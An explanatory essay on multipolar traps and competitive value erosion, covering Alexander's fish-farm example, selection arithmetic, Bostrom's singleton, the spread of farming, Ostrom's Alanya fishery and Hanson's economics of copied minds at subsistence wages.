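# Multipolar traps, competitive value erosion and the race for cosmic resources

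## What a multipolar trap is and how it could cost humanity its future

In a multipolar trap, each of many competitors gains by giving up something valued, so all of them give it up and all end up worse off. Arms races are the standard example, since each country buys weapons because its neighbours do, and none is safer as a result. There is a small literature in philosophy, economics and AI governance on whether such traps could decide the long-run future. The worry is that competition among states, firms or future kinds of agent could slowly eliminate most of what people care about, even without a war or plague. Some who share this worry want a single authority, perhaps a superintelligent AI, to limit competition. Other writers doubt that competitive pressure is strong enough to cause such a loss, or that the outcome would be so terrible.

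The best-known statement of this worry is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Moloch is an ancient god of child sacrifice, whom Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* blames for the ugliness of modern civilisation. Alexander uses the name for incentives that everyone follows despite hating them.

One of his examples is a lake with a thousand identical fish farms, each with a different owner. In clean water, a farm earns $1,000 a month. But each farm produces waste that cuts the earnings of every farm on the lake, including its own, by $1 a month. With a thousand farms polluting, each one loses $1,000 a month and earns nothing. Then someone invents a filter that removes a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. All the owners install one, and each farm earns $700 a month.

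An owner called Steve gets tired of paying and switches his filter off. He earns $999 while the others earn $699, so they start to copy him. By the time 400 filters are off, Steve earns $600, less than he made when everyone filtered, and the owners still running filters earn only $300. Steve then proposes a pact to keep the filters on. Everybody signs except Mike, who earns $999 while the others earn $699, and owners start switching their filters off again.

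If *k* farms run without a filter, each of them earns 1,000 − *k* dollars a month, and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *k*. An owner who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses $1 to his own pollution, so he gains $299 whatever the others do. The other 999 owners lose $1 each, so every filter switched off makes the owners as a group $700 poorer, even though it benefits the one who does it. Once all the filters are off, everyone earns nothing, but no owner has a financial reason to act alone, because switching his filter back on would lose him $299 a month.

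Every owner can foresee the result, but none has a better option. Changing who owns the lake's farms would change this. For an owner with more than 300 farms, each filter would pay for itself, and an owner of all thousand would run every filter purely for profit.

### The general form, and what has held it back

The general pattern in Alexander's fish example is that people compete on some measure, such as profit, territory or number of offspring, and a chance arises to do better on it by sacrificing something else. Those who take the chance prosper and replace those who refuse. Once everyone left has taken it, their relative positions are the same as before, but the thing they sacrificed is gone. Then the next chance arises. In milder cases nobody is eliminated, but a change that nearly everyone favours still fails to happen. For instance, no single scientist gains by being the first to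 adopt stricter statistics.

The world still has plenty of art and leisure, so something must be limiting this process. Alexander names four such limits.

The first brake on competition is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the animals that find it temporarily have more than they can eat. He thinks humanity is living through a similar period, in which people can spend time on music and philosophy without losing out to rivals who don't. The second is physical limits. A slaveholder who denied his slaves food and sleep would get less work out of them, and a sect trying to outbreed its neighbours is limited by the nine months each pregnancy takes. The third is what people want. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to sell to Americans who like good coffee and hire Ethiopians who like decent pay, so its competition with other plantations partly benefits both groups. The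 fourth is coordination, which he defines as an agreement plus a way to enforce it. A government can make filters compulsory, and on a smaller scale, students can discourage cheating by shunning those who cheat.

Alexander regards coordination as the only one of the four restraints on competition that gives good reason for hope, because he expects technology to weaken the others. Suppose the plantations discover a pesticide that raises yields but sickens customers, and the customers don't know. The plantations could then profit by selling coffee that their customers wouldn't want if they knew. If robots could pick the coffee, the plantations would no longer need workers and would lose their reason to care what workers want. Beings that could copy themselves, without a nine-month pregnancy, could use up any surplus very fast. Coordination can fail too, because governments consist of people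 competing for office and money, who can fall into traps themselves. Alexander may be too gloomy (José Luis Ricón, replying on the blog Nintil, thinks even a little concern for others can make a large difference), but his list is useful even to someone who rejects his forecast, because it identifies the particular restraints that might fail.

### Giving in and dying out

The lake can end up polluted in two ways. When 700 filters are off, the owners still running theirs break even, and if more are switched off, they lose money every month. A stubborn owner can then give in and switch off his filter, or he can keep it running until he goes bankrupt and sells to someone less scrupulous, who switches it off. The number of working filters falls by one in both cases, so counting them would not show which had happened.

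Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described both routes in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Once one group finds a competitive advantage, all the other groups eventually come under pressure from it and either adopt its ways or lose their resources to it.

The difference affects whether anyone can undo the damage. Owners who gave in still want clean water and would vote for a law that made everyone filter, but owners who went bankrupt have no vote. Another of Alexander's examples shows pure replacement. Some rats land on an empty island full of food and have time to make art. After a few generations there are ten thousand of them, which is all the island can feed. From then on, a sect that gives up art to forage loses slightly fewer of its members in each generation than the others do, until no rat makes art, even though no individual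 rat had to change its mind.

Guive Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that competition may also change what the competitors value. If it does, a later chance to stop competing and choose freely comes too late, because they will already want something different.

### The arithmetic of selection

How fast does replacement work? Selection pressure is the tendency of a trait to spread because those who have it grow or reproduce faster than those who lack it. Fitness is the rate at which a type of agent multiplies, or gains resources, relative to its rivals. Suppose there are two types, and the faster one multiplies by a factor of 1 + *s* for every 1 that the slower one manages. The useful quantity is the odds, meaning the number of the faster type divided by the number of the slower. In each generation the odds grow by that same factor:

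odds after *t* generations = starting odds × (1 + *s*)^*t*

The result is the same whether the total population is growing, shrinking or stuck at a ceiling, because anything that affects both types equally cancels out.

If a faster type starts as 1 percent of the population and has a 1 percent advantage per generation, it will make up half the population after about 462 generations. That is the time its odds take to grow from 1 to 99 to even, or ln 99 / ln 1.01 generations. For most of that time an observer would see little change. The type's share is still under 3 percent after 100 generations and only about 9 percent after 231, halfway through the period. It reaches 99 percent another 462 generations after reaching half.

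| Advantage per generation | Generations to reach half, starting at 1% | Generations to reach half, starting at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 4,600 | about 13,800 |
| 1% | about 462 | about 1,388 |
| 10% | about 48 | about 145 |

Hardly anybody today wants to fill the universe with copies of themselves, but that rarity is a weak defence. As the last column shows, a type that starts out ten thousand times rarer needs only about three times as long.

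But the calculation needs three things, and each can fail.

Offspring, copies or successor firms must inherit the trait. If the faster type has a one percent growth advantage but one in a hundred of its offspring reverts in each generation, its relative growth factor is 1.01 × 0.99, which is slightly below 1, so the advantage disappears.

**Selection depends on a steady advantage.** If a group has a one percent advantage for a hundred generations and then a one percent handicap for a hundred more, the odds end up about where they began. Assadi thinks this is part of the reason the modern world looks so little like a selection process. Technology changes so quickly that no set of institutions stays advantageous for long enough to displace the others. If technological progress slows or stops, we lose that protection. An advantage can also grow as a trap closes. In the lake example, Steve at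 first makes about 1.4 times what a filter user makes, and by the time 400 filters are off, he makes twice what a filter user makes.

At 25 years per generation, 462 human generations take about 11,500 years, and it is hard to believe that anything about human society will stay the same for that long. Something that copied itself once a day would go through as many generations in about fifteen months.

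The formula shows which type becomes common, but the case for alarm also requires that this type be worse than the one it displaced, which the formula does not show.

### Value erosion, existential risk and evolutionary futures

Value erosion, a term from Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2020), is a lasting, drastic loss of what makes the future good, caused by competition rather than by a sudden disaster. Dafoe starts from the familiar worry that AI developers in a race will cut corners on safety because the careful ones fall behind. He extends this reasoning to any human value that trades off against competitive performance, since intense competition gives decision-makers a reason to sacrifice it. Dafoe suggests that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. In the long run, he writes, the same pressure could spread forms of life,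 whether countries, companies or autonomous AIs, that lock in bad values. Dafoe (2022) lists value erosion as one of four clusters of risk from AI, alongside great-power war.

A multipolar trap is a strange sort of risk because it has no single culprit. Dafoe calls such risks structural and contrasts them with misuse and accidents, where somebody could have averted the harm by being better motivated or more careful. For example, nobody in particular is to blame for the urban sprawl that followed the combustion engine. Likewise, nobody in particular is to blame for the water in the lake, because each person is responsible for only $1 of the harm.

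By the usual definitions, something this slow can belong in the same category as an asteroid strike. In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord's later definition, which Dafoe uses, likewise covers extinction and any other destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions require the loss to be large and irreversible, but neither requires it to be fast or to kill anyone.

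Assadi describes two ways competition could make a loss permanent. If technology eventually stagnates, the practices that are advantageous at that point may stay advantageous, and dominant, indefinitely. Competition could also change what agents want, until nobody is left who would wish to go back. A future that still has value can be a large enough loss if it falls dramatically short of what was possible. Assadi thinks the best achievable future could be many times better than a merely good one, if only because so many people could one day live. A civilisation that only ever realised one percent of its potential would lose nearly as much as one that died out, even if its inhabitants were perfectly content.

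Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition between actors has pushed the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Value erosion is the bad version of this. The direction is compared with what the dominant actors would have picked before the competition began, had they been able to steer. A compromise that leaves every party somewhat dissatisfied still counts as chosen, and so does competition that somebody set up on purpose, like an election or a regulated market.

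The definition deliberately leaves out whether the result is good, since people can choose badly and an unchosen world can turn out well. Our own world is in large part the product of evolution, and it contains many good things. But the things that spread best are unlikely to always be the things worth having, and Assadi argues from this that an evolutionary future could plausibly be an existential catastrophe. That seems right, but the argument depends heavily on how good a future must be to avoid counting as a catastrophe. If anything drastically short of the best possible future counts as one, then a future that humanity chose with great care could easily count too. To show that competition is a special danger, one would need to show that it does worse than deliberate choice would, and Assadi leaves open how good an evolutionary future would be.

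### The single owner

On the lake, the trap disappears if one person owns everything. The equivalent for a whole civilisation is a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

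The concept of a singleton is much broader than world government. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that mostly stayed out of sight and enforced a few background conditions. Bostrom even counts a moral code, provided it enforces itself. A code could do this by requiring its followers to give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people follow it and can tell who else does, everyone outside has a selfish reason to join. If the code were detailed enough, it could coordinate behaviour across the whole of society without a government.

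These arrangements can all solve global coordination problems. Bostrom's examples include arms races, a scramble to colonise space that burns up its resources, and evolution towards dystopian outcomes. A singleton could deal with the last by changing which traits are rewarded. In the arithmetic above, it could tax the faster type until *s* fell to zero. Bostrom has argued elsewhere that only a singleton could keep evolution under control.

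He acknowledges the risk of a bad singleton. When a single country stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, its rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, and better ideas come in from abroad. A bad singleton would have no rivals, and there would be nowhere outside it for people to go or ideas to come from. With good enough surveillance, it might last forever.

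## Two historical cases: the spread of farming and the fishery at Alanya

Twelve thousand years ago, almost everyone lived by hunting and gathering. Farming then began independently in several places, and over thousands of years it replaced foraging nearly everywhere crops would grow. Assadi uses this as his main historical example of an outcome that competition produced and nobody chose.

In his account, a hectare of crops feeds more people than a hectare of wild plants and game, so farming societies grew larger than foraging bands. When growing populations brought the two into conflict over land, the farmers tended to win. Foragers could move away, die or take up farming. The geographer Jared Diamond called the move to farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because no one chose it. Stone Age people had no way to decide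 together whether farming should spread.

The spread of farming was a trap like the one on the lake only if farming made people worse off and spread through competition, rather than because foragers saw it and liked it.

### Were the first farmers worse off?

Early farming seems to have produced less food for an hour's work than foraging, which is evidence against the obvious explanation that people took it up because it was easier. In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, the economist Bowles (2011) estimated the calories people got per hour from each. He used data on recent foragers and on recent farmers who had hand tools and plenty of land, excluding anyone with guns or motor vehicles. He counted husking and grinding as work, and allowed for grain lost in storage or kept as seed. Farming yielded 1,041 kilocalories an hour and foraging 1,662. At those rates,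 a forager needs about 72 minutes to get 2,000 kilocalories, roughly a day's food, and a farmer needs about 115.

Farmers also wait months for the food their work produces, and they depend on a few crops that can all fail in the same year. When Bowles adjusts for delay and risk, farming's return falls from 63 percent of foraging's to 58 or 59 percent. These estimates are rough, since the sample is small and the returns to foraging vary widely. But most of the biases he identifies favour farming. Recent farmers have metal tools and seed improved over thousands of years, and recent foragers mostly live on poor land.

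According to Bowles, foragers could start planting without comparing farming and foraging as whole ways of life. A family that spends a few hours on a garden gives up only its least rewarding foraging, so a little farming can be worthwhile even if farming is worse on average. This doesn't explain why anyone would farm full time, because the more a family farms, the better the foraging it has to give up.

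Bowles explains this by looking at groups instead of families. In a few places, good soil or scarce game probably made farming the better option. People there moved less, which made children easier to raise, and the population grew. They also had grain and animals worth stealing, which may have led them to invest in weapons. Such a group could displace its neighbours even if its members worked harder for the same amount of food.

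The first farmers may also have been less healthy than earlier foragers. Hunger and disease in childhood stunt growth, so archaeologists use height as a rough guide to health. But genes also affect height, and the farmers who moved into Europe were genetically different from the foragers already there. To account for this, Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, studied 167 prehistoric Europeans for whom they had both bones and DNA. They compared the height estimated from each person's bones with the height predicted from their genes. Relative to the prediction, early farmers were 3.82 cm shorter than earlier foragers. However, the sample includes only 23 foragers, and when the researchers controlled more fully for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 cm, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12).

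Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found declining height in 14 analyses from several continents. But *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023) compared 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites and found that in some regions people had begun to shrink before farming began there. In the Levant and China, where people domesticated their own crops and combined farming with foraging for a long time, body size stayed fairly stable.

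Where farming did stunt people, the damage was not permanent. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, describe a gradual recovery in Central and Southeast Europe that took 6,000 years. Value erosion in Dafoe's sense has to last, so this loss of health doesn't qualify, even though it lasted millennia. The loss of the foraging way of life is a better candidate, if one thinks that way of life was worth keeping.

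### Replacement or adoption

Farming spread across Europe from Anatolia, in what is now Turkey, at about a kilometre a year. Most of the ancestry of early European farmers also came from Anatolia. If Europe's foragers had taken up farming because it appealed to them, most of those farmers would have been the foragers' descendants.

LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, simulated this advance with foragers learning to farm at different rates, and compared the results with DNA from 618 people of the period. In the simulations, converts' children also farm and help spread farming further. The more converts there are, the faster Anatolian ancestry declines with distance. The pattern in the DNA fits a rate at which only one farmer in a thousand converted a forager each year. At that rate, learning made farming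 spread only about half a percent faster than it would have without converts.

Most of Europe's foragers resemble the owners in the lake example who went bankrupt, rather than those who gave in. But some joined the farmers or had children with them, and foragers account for 10 to 15 percent of modern Europeans' ancestry.

But farmers could replace foragers without conquering them. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, used 67 ancient genomes to model the spread of farming into central Europe. They estimate that the farmers' effective population, a genetic measure related to the number of people having children, was about five times the foragers'. Yet they found only limited competition between the two groups, who coexisted for many generations and mixed more over time. Assadi therefore probably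 overstates the role of fighting, at least for this route. Even without fighting, a lasting difference in growth is enough for selection to occur.

In North Africa, many foragers kept more of their old way of life. Lipson, Ringbauer and colleagues (2025) studied remains from Tunisia and Algeria in *High continuity of forager ancestry in the Neolithic period*. At the Tunisian site of Doukanet el Khoutifa, people kept sheep or goats and some cattle from about 7,000 years ago, but archaeologists have found no domesticated plants there. People there still ate land snails, as local foragers had before them. Two individuals from the site had about 92 percent local ancestry. Further west, migrants brought farming to Morocco, but Jakobsson Lab's *Northwest African Neolithic initiated by migrants from Iberia and Levant* also reports farming groups there whose ancestors had lived in the region for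 thousands of years.

Local ancestry on its own doesn't prove that local people took up farming in large numbers. LaPolice and colleagues found that a modest number of converts to farming could keep a region's ancestry mostly local even when the farmers' own population growth drove the expansion. The Tunisian case is stronger because the stone tools, ornaments and much of the diet stayed local too.

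Other groups delayed farming or gave it up. In the Baltic region, people began using pottery about 7,400 years ago but, according to Stock and colleagues, didn't farm on a large scale until about 4,000 years ago. The ancestors of the Moriori were Polynesian farmers who settled the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand. Their crops wouldn't grow in the cold climate, so they went back to hunting and gathering.

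### Did anybody choose it?

These examples show that many groups had some choice about farming, but this is a weaker objection to Assadi than it seems, because he is talking about the overall result. People's choices can lead to a result that none of them chose, as when Steve switched off his filter and the lake ended up in a state where nobody could earn anything.

A more serious objection is that people might have chosen the result if they could. Farming populations grew, and parents may have thought that more surviving children were worth working longer hours and being a few centimetres shorter. They may also have liked having stored food and a permanent home. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi concedes that there are no memoirs by people who became farmers reluctantly, and he calls his account plausible. There is strong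 evidence that farming spread through Europe by population growth, but much weaker evidence that the people of the time would have rejected it.

Some foragers avoided this process because farmers couldn't reach them. Assadi suggests that the Andaman Islanders, in the Indian Ocean, may be an example. Before ships could reach the islands, the greater number of farmers elsewhere made no difference, and some Andamanese still live by foraging today. Assadi treats their isolation as an early form of defence dominance. But isolation protects people only until somebody can cross the water. In 1835, Māori invaders reached the Chatham Islands by ship and killed or enslaved the Moriori.

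### The fishers of Alanya

Foragers on several continents couldn't have met to agree on limits to farming, but people who share a stretch of coast can easily meet. The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the classic argument that they would still ruin what they share. In "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), he imagines a pasture open to everyone. Each herdsman keeps adding animals until the grass is ruined, for the same reason that the fish farmers pollute their lake. Assadi notes that Hardin assumed only a state could prevent this, either by managing the land or by dividing it into private property and enforcing the owners' rights.

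The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many communities that had managed without either. One was the fishing community of Alanya, on the south coast of Turkey, where fishers had been competing for the best spots, sometimes violently. In the 1970s they developed a system that worked as follows:

1. They limited the number of fishing licences, which gave them a list of who was allowed to fish.
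2. They divided the fishing area into numbered sites, spaced so that boats at neighbouring sites didn't interfere with each other.
3. Each licensed fisher drew lots for a starting site.
4. Every day, each fisher moved along by one site, so that over the year everyone had a turn at all of them.
5. The fishers monitored one another and enforced the rules themselves.

Under these rules, a fisher can't get a better site by setting out earlier or threatening his neighbour. Nobody is stuck with a bad site either, so fishers who draw one have little reason to overturn the lottery. Cheating is also easy to detect, because a fisher who takes a good site out of turn is likely to meet the person whose turn it is, who has the most to lose by letting him stay. The rotation only settles who fishes where, so it wouldn't prevent overfishing by itself. The limit on licences restrains the total catch.

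Assadi stresses that the system needed no outside power. That is true of its daily operation, but the Turkish state still had a background role. According to Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), the fishers deposited their agreed list of sites with the mayor and the local police each year.

Alanya was not a lone exception. Villagers in Switzerland and Japan have prevented the overuse of common land for centuries, and farmers in Spain and the Philippines have shared scarce water. By comparing arrangements that lasted with others that failed, Ostrom identified eight conditions, which she called design principles:

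1. It is clear who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and the benefits people get are in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and increase for serious or repeated offences.
6. Users have a cheap and quick way to settle disputes.
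7. Outside governments respect the users' right to organise.
8. If the resource is part of a larger system, small groups manage their own parts within larger organisations.

These help explain why an arrangement like Alanya's is hard to reproduce among larger competitors, though Ostrom didn't present them as a guarantee of success.

### States, firms and star systems

States can write their own rules, and everybody knows which states exist. But monitoring is harder for them than for fishers, because openness can be dangerous. In one of Assadi's examples, the United States might struggle to prove it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without revealing information that would make retaliation easier to prevent.

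Penalties are a bigger problem because, while a fisher who cheats gets a good day's catch, a state that cheats may become too powerful to punish. Assadi imagines two countries that agree the stronger one would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war between them. They could avoid the war by giving the stronger country 60 percent of whatever is in dispute. But this would strengthen it, and nothing would stop it from making new demands. The weaker country may therefore refuse a deal that would have spared both a war.

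States sometimes cooperate without a ruler above them, as when they agreed to limit CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. This was probably easier than disarmament, because a country that secretly kept using CFCs would hardly have become strong enough to conquer its neighbours.

Firms have courts to enforce their contracts, so they can make binding promises more easily. But they often have trouble meeting Ostrom's seventh condition, because competition law generally forbids rival firms from limiting output or dividing up a market, even to stop a race that harms everyone. They also struggle to keep a fixed list of members when new firms can enter the market, perhaps from a country with looser rules.

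Independent settlements around different stars would have trouble with almost all eight conditions. Light from even the nearest star takes more than four years to reach us. If settlers there broke an agreement, people here would find out more than four years later, and a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need about another forty years to reach them. Even in a simple dispute, one question and its answer would take more than eight years. The settlers also couldn't take turns at the best sites, as the fishers did every morning.

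## Copied minds working at subsistence wages

Europe's first farmers outgrew the foragers around them, but more children also meant more people to share the harvest. In 1798 the English economist Thomas Malthus argued that this keeps people poor whenever a population can grow faster than its output. In good times people have more children, who grow up to work the same amount of land, so each worker produces less and incomes fall. The population stops growing only when incomes are so low that deaths match births, a level economists call subsistence. A better plough raises incomes only until the population grows enough to bring them back down.

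A fall in population can also raise living standards. The Black Death cut England's population from 4.8 million to 2.6 million, leaving the survivors with nearly twice as much land each. The World Economic Forum's *Breaking out of the Malthusian trap* (2020) links the rise in living standards at that time to the smaller population.

Two hundred years ago almost 80 percent of people lived in extreme poverty. The figure is now around 10 percent, according to Our World in Data's *A history of global living conditions*. Output had begun to grow faster than population. English farmers now get about ten times as much food from the same land as they did four centuries ago, according to Our World in Data's *Rising yields, falling hunger*. Between 1960 and 2020 the world economy grew by more than 600 percent, while the population grew by about 160 percent.

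Better technology only partly explains rising average income. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) points out that average income can rise only if population grows more slowly than output. He attributes slow human population growth partly to many people wanting far fewer children than they could support. Even parents who want many children can have only about one a year, and each child takes about 15 years to mature.

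The first reason has become stronger lately, and Malthus's problem now looks remote for people who reproduce biologically. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that humanity is probably having too few children to replace itself, for the first time ever. They add that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back up to replacement level. Singapore spends billions to encourage parenthood, yet its fertility rate fell to 0.87 births per woman in 2025, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

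### A worker for the price of a computer

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if workers could be copied like software. An emulated mind is a working software copy of a human brain, which its owner can duplicate at will. To make one, engineers would scan a brain, record each cell and its connections, and run a model of it on a computer. They wouldn't need to understand how the brain thinks, just as a programmer can move a program to a new machine without knowing how it works. A good enough model would behave as the original person did and could do that person's job.

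Hanson's example is an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy, which would have her skills and memories but not her job, her spouse or her belongings. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. The copy doesn't need savings, because it can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

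Suppose clients spend $100 million a year on contract lawyers, however many there are, so 1,000 human lawyers would earn $100,000 each. Suppose also that the hardware and power for one copy cost $5,000 a year, including loan repayments. The lawyer thinks a copy's life is worth living if it has another $1,000 a year for itself, so she agrees to more copies as long as the wage is above $6,000.

| Lawyers at work | Yearly wage | Left over after $6,000 |
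|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $94,000 |
| 2,000 | $50,000 | $44,000 |
| 4,000 | $25,000 | $19,000 |
| 8,000 | $12,500 | $6,500 |
| 16,000 | $6,250 | $250 |

Copying stops at about 16,700 lawyers, when the wage reaches $6,000. Human lawyers who can't live on that have to find other work or other income.

If clients spent twice as much, there would be twice as many copied lawyers, and they would still earn $6,000. Demand determines the number of copies, and the cost of making another copy determines the wage. Human lawyers are different because a high wage today can't produce more adults for about twenty years.

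In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson says the wage for a job would fall to the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two good candidates to compete. Training a lawyer might cost $500,000, but spread over 16,700 copies, that is about $30 each. Rare talent would also stop commanding a high price, since the best lawyer would be as easy to copy as a mediocre one. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson infers that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now, because lawyers would no longer cost more than janitors.

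Copies also use hardware while they rest. One that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen needs hardware all day, so a copy that starts fresh, works for eight hours and then ends can do the same work with a third of the hardware time. Hanson expects most copies at any given time to be short-lived like this, and to think of their ending as forgetting an afternoon.

### Whose copies would fill the jobs

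Most people would refuse to be copied on these terms, but their refusal wouldn't keep wages up. A lawyer who wanted $20,000 a year for each of her copies would stop making them once there were 4,000 lawyers at work and the wage had fallen to $25,000, but her less demanding colleague would continue. Hanson's argument holds even if only a few people are like the colleague, as long as there are too many to form a cartel. Eventually most contract lawyers would be copies of whichever competent people would accept the least.

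This is selection by replacement, as with the rats who gave up art, but much faster. A copy starts with exactly the original's values, so the trait isn't lost between generations, as it can be when children rebel. Lenders would speed up the selection by seeking the people most likely to repay, who would tend to have the most extreme or most pliable values.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) guesses that most emulated minds, or "ems", would be copies of about a thousand people. He pictures them as focused workaholics, as able as Olympic medallists or heads of state. If scanning a brain costs much more than copying the scan, the first people scanned would have an advantage, because their copies would already have experience and a reputation. Hanson concluded in 1994 that delaying the technology would make the outcome less equal, since cheaper computers would let copies of the first few minds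 fill the labour market more quickly.

He doesn't expect selection to favour copying for its own sake. A mind that made copies it couldn't support would become common for a time, but then its lineage would run out of money. In the long run, selection would favour minds that invested in whatever earned their lineage the highest return, whether copies, skills or rest, and gave up any pleasure that didn't pay for itself.

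### How fast the economy would double

*The Age of Em* assumes that an economy of emulated minds would double about once a month. Hanson extrapolates this rate partly from history. The forager population doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming population about every 1,000 years, and industrial output about every 15 years. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to weeks or months. He also points to a 3D printer that could make half its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks.

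These are weak grounds for such a precise figure. The historical projections rest on three growth rates, and Hanson himself calls them "clearly fantastic". Caplan, reviewing the book on Econlib (2016), expects zoning laws, scarce materials and jobs that still need humans to slow everything down, and would be amazed if the economy's growth rate even doubled. Hanson made a similar projection in the 1990s, with a median forecast that the world economy would start doubling every year or two around 2025, which has not happened.

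A more cautious estimate comes from Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which uses a standard model of economic growth:

growth rate = (*g* + *h* × *n* + *m* × *p*) / (1 − *k* − *m*)

Here *g* is the rate at which general technology improves, *n* is human population growth, and *p* is how fast computers get cheaper. The other letters measure how much output depends on human labour (*h*), computers (*m*) and other capital (*k*). Hanson sets *g* at 1 percent, *n* at 1.5 percent, *h* at 0.25, *m* at 0.02 and *k* at 0.5. If computer prices halve every two years, *p* is about 35 percent. With these values, the economy grows 4.3 percent a year and doubles every 16 years, much as in recent history.

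Now suppose machines can do all human jobs. The 0.25 moves from *h* to *m*, growth rises to 45 percent a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months. The fastest-improving input accounts for over a quarter of production instead of a fiftieth, and the economy can produce more of it to meet demand for workers. Wages fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years.

So total wealth can soar while the typical worker gets poorer. The wage argument requires only that the number of workers be able to grow faster than output. It doesn't depend on monthly doubling, or even on doubling every 18 months.

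### Why more space would not help

A civilisation growing this fast could not avoid poverty by expanding into space, because its population would outgrow its territory. Suppose settlers spread in every direction at the speed of light, the fastest physics allows. After *t* years they hold a sphere with a radius of *t* light years and a volume proportional to *t*³. Between year 1,000 and year 2,000 the radius doubles, so the territory grows eightfold. A population that doubled every year would grow over the same period by a factor of 2^1000, a number with 302 digits.

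Bostrom makes this point in a footnote. Territory grows polynomially, meaning as a fixed power of time, while unrestrained reproduction can be exponential.

Slower reproduction would only delay the problem. In year *t* the sphere's volume grows at a rate of 3/*t* a year, which is 0.3 percent in year 1,000 but only 0.0003 percent in year one million. A population growing at any constant rate, however low, will eventually outpace it.

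A population can't grow by a factor of 2^1000 on eight times as much matter. Resources per head would shrink until minds could no longer afford to make copies, as happened with the lawyers. More space would support more minds but wouldn't make any of them richer in the long run.

### The dream time

Hanson's essay *This is the Dream Time* (2009), published on his blog Overcoming Bias, argues that today's prosperity is a brief exception that people mistake for the norm. Our ancestors lived near subsistence, and he expects our distant descendants to do so too. If incomes doubled only once a century, in a million years they would be 10^3000 times as high as now, but our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Growth in income per person therefore has to stop, and after that even slow population growth would use up the surplus.

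Low birth rates don't reassure him, because groups such as the Hutterites, a Christian sect whose families averaged nine children for about a century, grow much faster than the societies around them. He expects such groups to eventually make up most of the population unless there is strong central control.

Hanson calls our era a dream because wealth protects people from the consequences of false beliefs and of values that don't help them leave descendants. His main example is having few children, but he also includes much of our spending on art, medicine and politics, which he thinks is largely showing off. Someone who values art for its own sake can accept his explanation of why there is so much of it now and still be alarmed at the prospect of this era ending. Alexander compares the same temporary plenty to a whale carcass on the sea floor.

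The dream time thesis is more convincing for copies than for people. A sect with nine children per family will not take over if enough of the children leave. Hanson answered in 1994 that selection would also act on openness to outsiders' ideas, so the groups that lasted would be those whose children stayed. That could take a great many generations, and society would have to stay similar enough for the same groups to keep their advantage. Copies would avoid most of this delay. Looking back fifteen years later in *Dreamtime Drift*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that he hadn't thought much about how hard and painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be.

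### Rich owners and contented workers

Subsistence wages for copies need not make humans poor. In the lawyer example, about $83 million of the $100 million that clients spend pays for hardware and power, so people who own shares in those industries could do very well. In Hanson's growth model, human incomes rise along with the economy if humans keep a constant share of the capital. He pictures ordinary people as comfortable retirees living on their investments. Caplan objects that Hanson then should not call them marginalised, since a group that owns nearly everything is in charge even if it does no work.

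But many people own little besides their ability to work. Hanson told io9 that people without assets "may or may not get charity from other humans".

The owners would also have to hold on to their property. Fast copies might live through a hundred generations in one calendar year. Caplan calculates that if each generation had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human wealth, the chance in a year would be about 40 percent, because 1 − 0.995^100 is roughly 0.4. Hanson replies that workers today don't rob retirees, partly because they depend on the same courts and banks. He would integrate copies into human society rather than treat them as property. Caplan's figure is only an illustration, and it assumes that each generation's risk is independent. Still, it shows that an arrangement that seems very safe to the copies might not last a human lifetime.

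Even if the owners stay rich, they will be a tiny minority. After a conversation with Hanson, Caplan reported on Econlib that the two nearly agreed that humans would consume well above subsistence while far more numerous machines earned only enough to keep running. Whether this future is bad then depends mainly on what life is like for the machines.

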